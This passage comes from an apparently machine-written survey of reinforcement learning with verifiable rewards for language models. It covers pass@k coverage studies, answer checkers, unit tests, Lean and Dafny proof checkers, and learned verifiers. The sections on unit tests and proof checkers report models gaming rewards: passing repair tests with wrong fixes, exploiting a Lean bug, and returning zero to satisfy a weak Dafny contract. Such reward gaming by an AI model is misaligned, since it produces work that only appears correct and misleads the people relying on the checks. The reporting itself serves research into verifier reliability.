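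Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they computed the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's responses, and found it was about the same as for the base model's own more typical responses. Two problems are too few to support a general claim, but the result is consistent with the pass@k curves.

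By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every *k* after distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose written solutions it learned to imitate. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training on written solutions with reinforcement learning, using the same base model and the same problems. Supervised training kept or widened coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning was ahead with one attempt (41% to 36%) but behind with 256 (55% to 67%).

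Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning methods do not extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can do. Their evidence comes largely from benchmarks where the base models solve most problems within a few hundred attempts. Training on these models can therefore add few newly solved problems, while many problems that the base models solve only rarely could become unsolved.

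### Counting only valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. They then applied a measure they call CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning, are correct.

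On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model now stayed ahead of the base model at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data was collected, so the base model could not have memorized the answers. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, because the base model eventually solved most of the problems with valid reasoning.

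The trained model showed no advantage on Minerva even by the stricter measure, so lucky guesses do not explain that result. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers did not prepare the model for physics problems with free-form answers.

For the stricter measure, Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each response several times. They reported results for accepting a response if any verdict was favorable, if most were, or only if all were. If the judge tends to reject valid but untidy reasoning, the measure will understate the base model's coverage. To check for this, the researchers read cases in which a model had a few correct answers but the judge had accepted none, and they agreed with the rejections.

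Programming avoids the problem, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained with reinforcement learning, with the distilled model it started from. The trained model kept its lead at large *k* on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Yue and colleagues had tested other models on the same benchmark and found that the starting model overtook the trained one as *k* grew, so the outcome seems to depend on how developers train the model.

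### Longer training

Training time may be one reason for the difference. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues suggested that earlier runs had stopped before the policy could explore. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more kinds of task. To keep its responses varied, they periodically updated the reference copy, which limits how far the policy can move from it, to a more recent version. They reported wider coverage on tasks the starting model did badly on, particularly logic puzzles.

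Wu and colleagues, who include four of the ProRL researchers, later checked the released models problem by problem, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. For the second version of the ProRL model, they counted:

| Problems solved at least once by | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only the trained model | 9 | 39 |
| Only the starting model | 62 | 113 |
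| Neither | 127 | 666 |

The trained model gained 48 problems and lost 175. Sampling luck alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. All eight trained models in the study lost more problems than they gained, though for some the difference was only a few problems.

The totals combine tasks with very different results. On one graph-coloring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the base and trained models both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, so training had only made the model more reliable. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. On BoxNet, where the model must plan how robot arms move boxes to their targets, an earlier version of ProRL outperformed the base model at every number of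 attempts tested.

Wu and colleagues checked only final answers, so with this many attempts, lucky guesses affect the results a great deal. Training makes a model's final answers less varied, so some of the "lost" problems may be ones the starting model solved only by guessing a wider range of answers. The gains on puzzles such as BoxNet are harder to explain by luck, because the model has to produce a whole plan that works.

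### Problems that the base model never solved

When a model is tested on public benchmarks, nobody outside its developer knows what the base model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of various lengths. They counted a response as correct only if every step matched the known solution, so pass@k excludes correct final answers reached through wrong steps.

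For problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. For longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model could still solve some of these within 128 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence". Training on them also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains disappeared when the training problems were already covered by pretraining or far too hard.

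The model also needed to see enough of a new setting in pretraining before reinforcement learning could transfer its skills there. In another experiment, the researchers changed the setting of the word problems, for example from a zoo to a school. Reinforcement learning could not transfer the model's skills when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but at 1% the skills transferred even to the longest problems.

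In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. In one family of problems, the model must build a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given color pattern. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

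Ordinary GRPO, with a reward of 1 for programs that passed every test and 0 for all others, made no progress. The researchers then split training into two stages:

- In stage one, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.
- In stage two, a program again earned a reward only if it passed every test. For about 450 updates the success rate stayed below 1%. It then climbed suddenly, and the final model solved the whole family.

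This is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make occasional successes reliable. No teacher supplied solutions, and programs cannot pass all the tests on a whole family of problems by luck. The base model's true success rate may not have been zero, because 12,800 failures in a row are compatible with an average rate of about 1 in 4,300. The rate was probably much lower than that, since ordinary training sampled 768 responses per update and still found nothing to learn from.

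Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning generalizes. They trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate exercises for features such as gravity and moving walls. Afterwards it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a different kind of insight, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path exactly.

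### How the same training can widen and narrow coverage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that a single training run both added abilities and made existing ones more reliable. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled 1,024 responses to each test problem before and after training.

| Benchmark | Single-attempt accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts |
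|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 27 → 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 23 → 25 of 30 |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 238 → 240 of 377 |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34 → 51 of 100 |

The AIME changes are too small to be conclusive. Of the two lost problems, the base model had solved one only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. An unchanged model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 on a problem would have a 37% chance of failing all of another 1,024 attempts. The gain on BoxNet is much larger, and it came from training on mathematics alone.

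Whether coverage and accuracy rose or fell also depended on the training data and the base model. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to the training set, BoxNet coverage rose further, to 67 problems, but CodeContests coverage fell to 228 even though single-attempt accuracy there rose to 31.6%. Google's Gemma-3-12B, trained on the same mathematics problems, became less reliable on the BoxNet problems it could already solve but began to solve others. Its single-attempt accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, while its coverage rose from 16 problems to 30.

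#### Old and new strategies

Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses from the Qwen base model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions. They used a language model to group the responses by the main idea of the solution, which they call its route. Training reduced the average number of routes per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that none of the 16 base responses to that question had used. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the range to search.

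The base model may still use a route that is missing from a sample of 16 responses. A route that appears in 5% of its responses will be absent from a set of 16 about 44% of the time. A second set of 16 base responses would also contain some routes missing from the first, so the 12.7% figure does not measure how many routes training created. Even in the binary-search example, the base model might have used that method in up to 17% of its responses. Training clearly made the method more common, but the sample cannot show that the method was new.

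Larger samples lower this limit but never bring it to zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities gives no token a probability of exactly zero. Every possible response, including every correct solution, therefore has some probability under the base model, however tiny.

Test settings complicate the question because many evaluations discard the least likely tokens at each step, typically those that together make up the last 5% of the probability. A solution that needs one of these tokens cannot appear in the test, but it can appear in training if the software samples from all tokens, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' runs. Strictly speaking, then, training never adds a solution that was impossible before. In practice, it matters whether the solution was likely enough for training to find it.

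#### Reweighting

Cheng and colleagues explain their results with a simplified model in which a response consists of a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training makes a strategy more likely if it worked on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that resemble them. If training continues with only a very weak penalty for drifting from the base model, the policy keeps just the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, in the same proportions as before. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem is then:

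P(valid after training) = P(favored and valid before training) ÷ P(favored before training)

Suppose the base model uses strategy A for 90% of its attempts at a problem, B for 9.9% and C for 0.1%, and only C can solve it. If B and C work better on the training problems, the model stops using A, and C's share rises from 0.1% to 1%. Assuming the model executes C without errors, pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, rises from about 10% to 63%. If A and B work better on the training problems, the model stops using C and can no longer solve the problem. Training can therefore raise or lower pass@k without teaching the model a new strategy.

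This theoretical model explains why coverage tends to grow on tasks like BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeds and so has little coverage to lose, and to shrink on familiar mathematics. It does not show that training never creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of them. The experiments match the direction of its predictions, but they did not measure the strategy preferences it describes.

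*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* attributes the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, because training commits the policy to approaches that don't work on those problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, in another model of shared strategies, that once strategies specialize, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. That drop may barely affect pass@k. For example, if the success rate on an easy problem falls from 99% to 95%, pass@100 is practically unchanged. The pass@k curves of the base and trained models are guaranteed to cross only if the losses reach the hardest problems.

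Forgetting may also hide real gains. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems widened coverage the most, but long training on them made models forget easier ones. These losses can outweigh the gains on a task that the base model already does well, but the model has less to forget on an unfamiliar task.

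### When every sampled response is wrong

If every sampled response to a problem is wrong, GRPO learns nothing from that problem, even with a perfect accept-or-reject verifier. This becomes a limit well before the success rate reaches zero. With groups of 16 responses and a success rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a correct response. If a training run samples 20 groups for the problem, most likely none of them will contain a correct response to reward.

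Qu tested this with three small models that had learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Two of the models were still at zero after 150 GRPO updates. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average single-attempt accuracy of 48%. According to the logs, before training it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes were apparently enough for GRPO to reinforce.

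Qu then showed the two unsuccessful models 100 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning. The models succeeded in 5% to 6% of test attempts after seeing the examples, and in 31% to 45% after reinforcement learning. For these models, reinforcement learning worked only once they could sometimes combine the operations they already knew.

The limit applies to each problem separately, so a policy can still learn to solve a problem from rewards it earned on others. After Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B only on mathematics, its successes on one BoxNet problem rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024 attempts. When such transfer does not happen, developers can change the reward, the problems or the update rule.

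#### Partial credit

Partial credit gives different rewards to responses that are all wrong. If four programs pass 0, 1, 1 and 4 of ten tests, an accept-or-reject verifier gives them all the same reward, but a reward based on the share of tests passed gives the last one a positive advantage. Sun and colleagues used this kind of reward in stage one. Partial credit helps only if programs that pass more tests are closer to a full solution. On a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test.

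Partial credit also rewards wrong programs by design, so a policy can plateau at passing only the easy tests. Sun and colleagues' model plateaued this way, so they returned to the stricter reward once the model could find full solutions.

#### Easier problems

Training can start with problems that the policy sometimes solves and move on to harder ones as it improves, but practice on the easier problems must build skills that are useful for the harder ones. Sun and colleagues tried two intermediate families of problems, similar in difficulty, as preparation for their pattern-detection problems. Practice on matching more general patterns led to almost complete success, while practice on treating the colors as binary digits and comparing numbers did not.

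Training on a few worked solutions can also help a model solve problems it could not solve before. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find the boundary of a model's ability, where it solved problems only rarely or not at all. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near this boundary, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, finding the new boundary each time. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the gain does not show what rewards alone can do.

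#### Learning only from mistakes

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, it gives no signal when all responses fail. Giving each wrong response a fixed reward of −1 changes the policy even then. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models this way on wrong responses alone.

Each update lowers the score of a token in the wrong response and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If the sampled token had a probability of 60% and two alternatives had 30% and 10%, the scores change in the ratio −4 to +3 to +1, so most of the increase goes to the alternative that was already more probable.

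Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on incorrect responses, by penalizing them, raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did, and the model matched or beat the base model at *k* = 256. Training only on correct responses also raised pass@1, but the model scored below the base model for *k* above 8. Rewarding a correct response takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct solutions, whereas penalizing a wrong response shifts probability to the alternatives.

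This kind of update penalizes one wrong response without indicating which of the others is right. If the correct next step has a probability of 0.1%, it receives only a tiny share of the probability taken from the wrong response. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining what a model already knows, and they tested it on mathematics problems that the base models could often solve. The method may therefore be better at preserving rare solutions than at finding ones the model lacks. It also depends entirely on the verifier's rejections, because it doesn't train on accepted responses that could offset a mistaken rejection.

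## How do answer checkers, unit tests and proof checkers score reasoning, and where do they err?

Answer checkers for mathematics err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Proof checkers very reliably confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended claim.

### Answer checkers

An answer checker works in three steps:

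1. It extracts the final answer from the response, usually by looking for a box or a phrase such as "Final answer".
2. It normalizes the answer by removing differences that do not matter, such as extra spaces or commands that only change how a fraction looks on the page.
3. It compares the result with the reference answer. A simple checker compares the text character by character. Others compare numerical values, allowing for rounding, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal.

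A numerical comparison can match 0.5 to 1/2, which a text comparison cannot. Neither can match "one half", because neither can interpret English.

A checker can accept wrong answers if it extracts the final answer carelessly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested a deliberately bad checker that took the first number in a response as the answer. It accepted 83% of a set of wrong responses designed to expose such faults. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%. Ray also tested math-verify, Hugging Face's open-source checker, which accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected all ten, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for math-verify.

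Commonly used checkers rarely accept a wrong answer on ordinary responses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses to problems from four mathematics training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which responses were correct, and its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 1,000 examples. At least 99% of the responses each checker accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected many correct responses, especially in a fifth set, which covers physics, finance and other fields. The table gives the share of correct responses each checker accepted.

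| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (math-verify) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Averaged over the four mathematics sets, the three checkers accepted between 86% and 93% of correct responses.

The 99% figure is the checkers' precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. Precision depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a checker accepts 760 of them along with 8 wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but it accepts 8 of the 200 wrong responses, a false-positive rate of 4%. On a problem that the policy solves in only 2% of attempts, a checker with the same error rates would accept about twice as many wrong responses as correct ones.

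Many of the rejected answers were correct but written in a different form from the reference. For one problem, the reference answer was π/4 and the response gave 45°. These are the same angle, but a program that compares only the two expressions does not match them. Another response gave *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from *n*.

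The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that only these models solve the more complex problems, whose answers are harder to compare. A checker's false-negative rate may therefore rise as the policy improves.

Switching checkers can also change a benchmark score as much as training does. On Minerva, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.7% with a rule-based checker and 39.0% with GPT-4o as the judge. After reinforcement learning, those scores rose to 37.5% and 53.3%, respectively.

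#### How many rejected answers are correct?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how many of a common rule-based checker's rejections were wrong. They sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems and collected the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the checker. Two language models judged each of these, and the researchers counted a response as correct only if both models accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers read 200 of these 87,000 and found one mistake.

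The checker accepted most of the approximately one million responses sampled, so it rejected fewer than 38.5% of correct answers. Unless a large number of responses lacked a boxed answer, the false-negative rate was roughly 10%, which fits Huang and colleagues' results. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

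The rate was higher in training. When Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems, on average about 20% of all responses were false negatives. Early in training, the checker found no correct response in 50% of the groups, compared with 35% when the two language models judged the responses. GRPO therefore provided no training signal from many groups that contained a correct response.

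The choice of problems probably made this worse. The researchers picked problems that a DeepSeek model had apparently solved only once in four attempts, and some of these must have looked hard only because the checker had rejected correct answers. Developers who use an answer checker to select hard problems risk selecting ones the checker grades badly.

#### The same library, different verdicts

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures false negatives without an oracle. It rewrites 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number, so any rejection of a rewritten answer must be an error.

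Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them used the same library, math-verify, but one parsed answers as LaTeX, the notation in which models usually write formulas, and the other parsed them as plain expressions. These two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the answers.

Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it was designed to handle. Based on Xin's figures, scores would have ranged from about 42% to 87% if every configuration had been tested on every kind. Either way, two teams that report accuracy on the same benchmark may not have measured the same thing unless they used the same settings.

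Most of the failures had trivial causes. With the LaTeX setting, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of them. For example, the checker accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected it when a full stop followed. In a real response, the full stop usually falls outside the box that holds the answer. This may be why math-verify did much better in Huang and colleagues' tests, and it means that Xin's percentages do not predict error rates in training.

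A checker can also fail to return a verdict. Xin included a reference design that first compares text, then numbers, and finally uses algebra software. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers and was right about all the others. Training software must still assign a reward in such cases, and if it assigns zero, a crash on a correct answer becomes a false negative.

This configuration was also the only one of the four that accepted answers that were wrong by one. It treats two numbers as equal if

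|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

A tolerance like this is useful for rounded decimals, such as 3.1416 for π, but the permitted error grows with the reference answer. If the reference is 500, the permitted error is 0.05, so the checker rejects 501. If the reference is 10,000, the permitted error is exactly 1, so the checker accepts 10,001. If the reference is 2,000,000, the checker accepts anything within 200.

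In Xin's tests, this configuration rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false-positive rate on these answers was 16.0%, but that rate depends only on how many of the reference answers were that large. The fault would never cause a wrong whole number to be accepted on AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, but it would reward many near misses on counting problems with answers in the millions.

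### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input, usually in a sandbox and under a time limit, and compares the output with the expected one. Unit tests avoid many of the format problems that affect answer checkers because they check only the program's output, but they cover few of the possible inputs.

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its function starts from zero and replaces that value whenever it reaches a larger number. This works for every list that contains a positive number, but it wrongly returns zero for a list of only negative numbers. The function will pass a test suite that has no such list.

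Adding tests helps, but rare faults are hard to catch. If a wrong program fails on 1% of inputs, three randomly chosen tests will miss the fault 97% of the time, and 105 tests will still miss it 35% of the time. These test counts roughly match those of the MBPP benchmark, which has three tests per problem, and its extended version, MBPP+, which has about 35 times as many, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

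*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced the method behind the extended suites. A language model writes new test inputs, and a program alters existing ones to produce many more. The researchers enlarged HumanEval's tests about 80-fold and found many wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that pass@k fell by up to 28.9% as a result. The choice of tests mattered more than their number, since a suite 47 times smaller than the extended one was about as effective.

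Each new input also needs an expected output, which usually comes from running a reference solution. If that solution is wrong, the tests will reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

Extended tests can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of that 15.3% were wrong. The others presumably differed from the reference solution on inputs that the problem description did not cover. Stroebl and colleagues, who used extended tests to judge correctness, may therefore have counted some acceptable programs as wrong.

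The test software can also be faulty. One of Ray's deliberately bad verifiers ran only the tests that the model could see and accepted a printed copy of the expected answer in place of a working function. It accepted all 16 wrong programs in a small set modeled on HumanEval. A version with hidden tests that checked the returned values rejected all 16 and still accepted the four correct programs.

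#### Tests for software repair

Good tests are harder to write for software repair, because a fix must solve the reported problem without breaking anything else in a large project. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) searched for wrong fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a single attempt found such a fix for 18.4% of the sampled tasks, and repeated attempts found one for 28.5%. In R2E-Gym, another collection of repair tasks, the figure was at least 25.0%.

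These percentages are the share of tasks with a loophole, not the share of wrong fixes that the tests accept. A model trying to fix the bug may seldom find a loophole by accident. But if a policy finds one during training, the algorithm will reinforce its use as it would a correct fix.

Language models can easily write extra tests, but these tend to err by rejecting correct code. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote for repair tasks were defective and rejected the project's own correct fix. Adding such tests to a suite would replace some false positives with false negatives.

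### Proof checkers

Unlike unit tests, which can cover only some inputs, a proof can cover all of them. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement, in which every term has an exact definition. The policy then writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so it would not accept a lucky guess that may satisfy an answer checker.

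Several AI results in mathematics have come with machine-checked proofs. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Harmonic's Aristotle system reached gold-medal standard in 2025. It also proved long-standing open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Anyone who trusts the checker can accept these proofs without trusting the model that wrote them.

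Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended meaning, which can be slow. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a result in advanced mathematics, a team of experts needed a month just to translate the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean.

#### When the formal statement is wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, with about 10,000 problems in total. Its automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. In 398 of these, the checks proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem. The rest are warnings that a person would need to review. Because many of the versions overlap, the totals count some faults more than once and do not give an error rate.

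Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The formula (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* holds for all integers, but it fails for Lean's natural numbers when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, because the left side is 0 + 3, or 3. Division by zero also gives zero. Someone who overlooks these conventions when translating a problem can turn a true theorem into a false one that no model can prove.

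Other faults make a problem too easy. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its formal statement left out the equality cases. In an early version of the benchmark CombiBench, one theorem had contradictory conditions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a short proof unrelated to the intended problem was enough.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong. The benchmark ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The values *x* = 1 and *y* = 4 solve the equation and give *u* = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula is *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

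In training, a statement that is too easy has the same effect as a false positive, because the policy earns a reward without solving the intended problem. If a statement is impossible to prove, every response in its group fails. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the statements, they found that the faults had raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

Proof checkers could be used more widely if a model translated ordinary answers into formal statements, but even a sound kernel cannot correct a bad translation. Gupta and Joshi cite one system that uses this approach, in which only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct. Huang and colleagues found 99% for simple answer checkers, although the two tests used different data.

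### Can a model trick a compiler?

A compiler checks only that code follows the rules of the programming language. Checking whether the program does its job usually falls to unit tests, and Srivastava and Aggarwal acknowledge in their survey that a policy will exploit gaps in them. They still argue that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking, since a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker".

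Proof checkers such as Lean can accept invalid proofs. Until version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean allowed a command to report success for a theorem that had not passed the kernel's normal check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the bug affected at least three of the proofs DeepSeek had claimed for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Another command lets Lean rely on the output of compiled code instead of a full proof, and compiler bugs have made it possible to "prove" false statements this way. Developers can avoid this problem by forbidding the command during training.

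A weak specification is harder to guard against, because a verifier that works perfectly can still reward a useless program. Tan used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a contract that specifies what it must do. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract for every possible input. During training, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

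Tan then examined the model's responses to five of these problems. One asked for an algorithm to pack cowbells into boxes, but its contract required only that the result not be negative. The model's program returned zero for every input, which satisfied the contract, so the verifier accepted it. In another problem, the contract included a function that already computed the answer, and the model's program called it. That program was correct, but writing it required none of the skill the problem was meant to teach.

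Five problems are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. When Tan repeated the training on a set without the weakest and most revealing contracts, the reward on held-out problems never rose above 0.247. But the new set also added problems from other sources and left out the easiest ones, which would have lowered the reward even if the model had taken no shortcuts in the first run.

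## How do learned verifiers score reasoning, and where do they err?

A learned verifier is a language model that scores responses. Unlike an answer checker, it can recognize that "one half" matches a reference answer of 0.5, and it can judge a proof written in ordinary English. But most learned verifiers accept more wrong responses than answer checkers do, and they are least reliable on hard problems and on responses from strong models.

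There are four common designs:

| Design | Output | Usual training data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome classifier | One score for the whole solution | Solutions with a label for the final answer |
| Process reward model | A score for each step | Solutions with a label on every step |
| Generative verifier | Written reasoning, then a verdict | Solutions with a known verdict |
| Reference-based judge | Whether the answer matches the reference | Answers, references and verdicts, or no special training |

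The designs overlap. A reference-based judge may give its verdict at once or reason first, and a generative verifier may label every step.

### From whole solutions to single steps

Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an outcome classifier to predict whether a solution to a grade-school math problem has the right final answer. They sampled many solutions to each training problem and labeled each one by checking its final answer. For a new problem, their system generated many solutions and returned the one the classifier scored highest. These labels are easy to produce, but they count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through faulty steps.

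In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual steps in solutions, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels. A process reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance that each step is correct, and the product of these estimates is the solution's score. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being correct, the solution scores about 60%. The process reward model selected correct solutions to competition problems more often than an outcome classifier did.

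Step labels are expensive and sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of PRM800K's labels. In an experiment they describe, a policy trained with GRPO against a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased. Rephrasing leaves the logic unchanged, so that part of the gain came from wording.

### Verifiers that reason before the verdict

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Whether a solution is correct is a true-or-false question, so developers can train a verifier by reinforcement learning, as they would a policy. Shi and Jin (2025) trained one this way at ByteDance in *Heimdall*. A DeepSeek model wrote 16 solutions to each competition problem, and a program labeled them by comparing their final answers with the reference answer. The verifier saw only the problem and a solution. It earned a reward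 of 1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise.

Shi and Jin left problems out of the training set if the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. On those problems, the verifier could have earned the reward just by recognizing whether the problem was easy or hard, without finding any mistake. The verifier was less accurate when they kept these problems in.

Training raised Heimdall's accuracy at judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%, compared with 80.9% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Taking the majority of 64 verdicts raised it to 97.5%. Shi and Jin had used these problems to choose the final version of the model, but accuracy with voting was almost as high, at 96.0%, on AIME 2025, which they had not used. More votes did not remove the remaining errors, because the verifier kept making the same mistakes. Some were on problems that were not the hardest. For example,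 Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to a problem that the DeepSeek model solved in 67% of its attempts.

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) reports that generative verifiers are now common in training for mathematics and science, but most verifiers for code still give only a score. The study trained models to judge programs without running them. Each example contained two to five programs for the same task, exactly one of which passed every test, and the verifier earned a reward for choosing it. Learning from their own current responses, as in GRPO, mattered most for verifiers with 1.5 billion parameters, while written reasoning mattered most for those with 14 billion. At the larger size, a simpler method that learned from a fixed set of responses was competitive with GRPO and used less than a fifth of the compute.

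### Grading proofs

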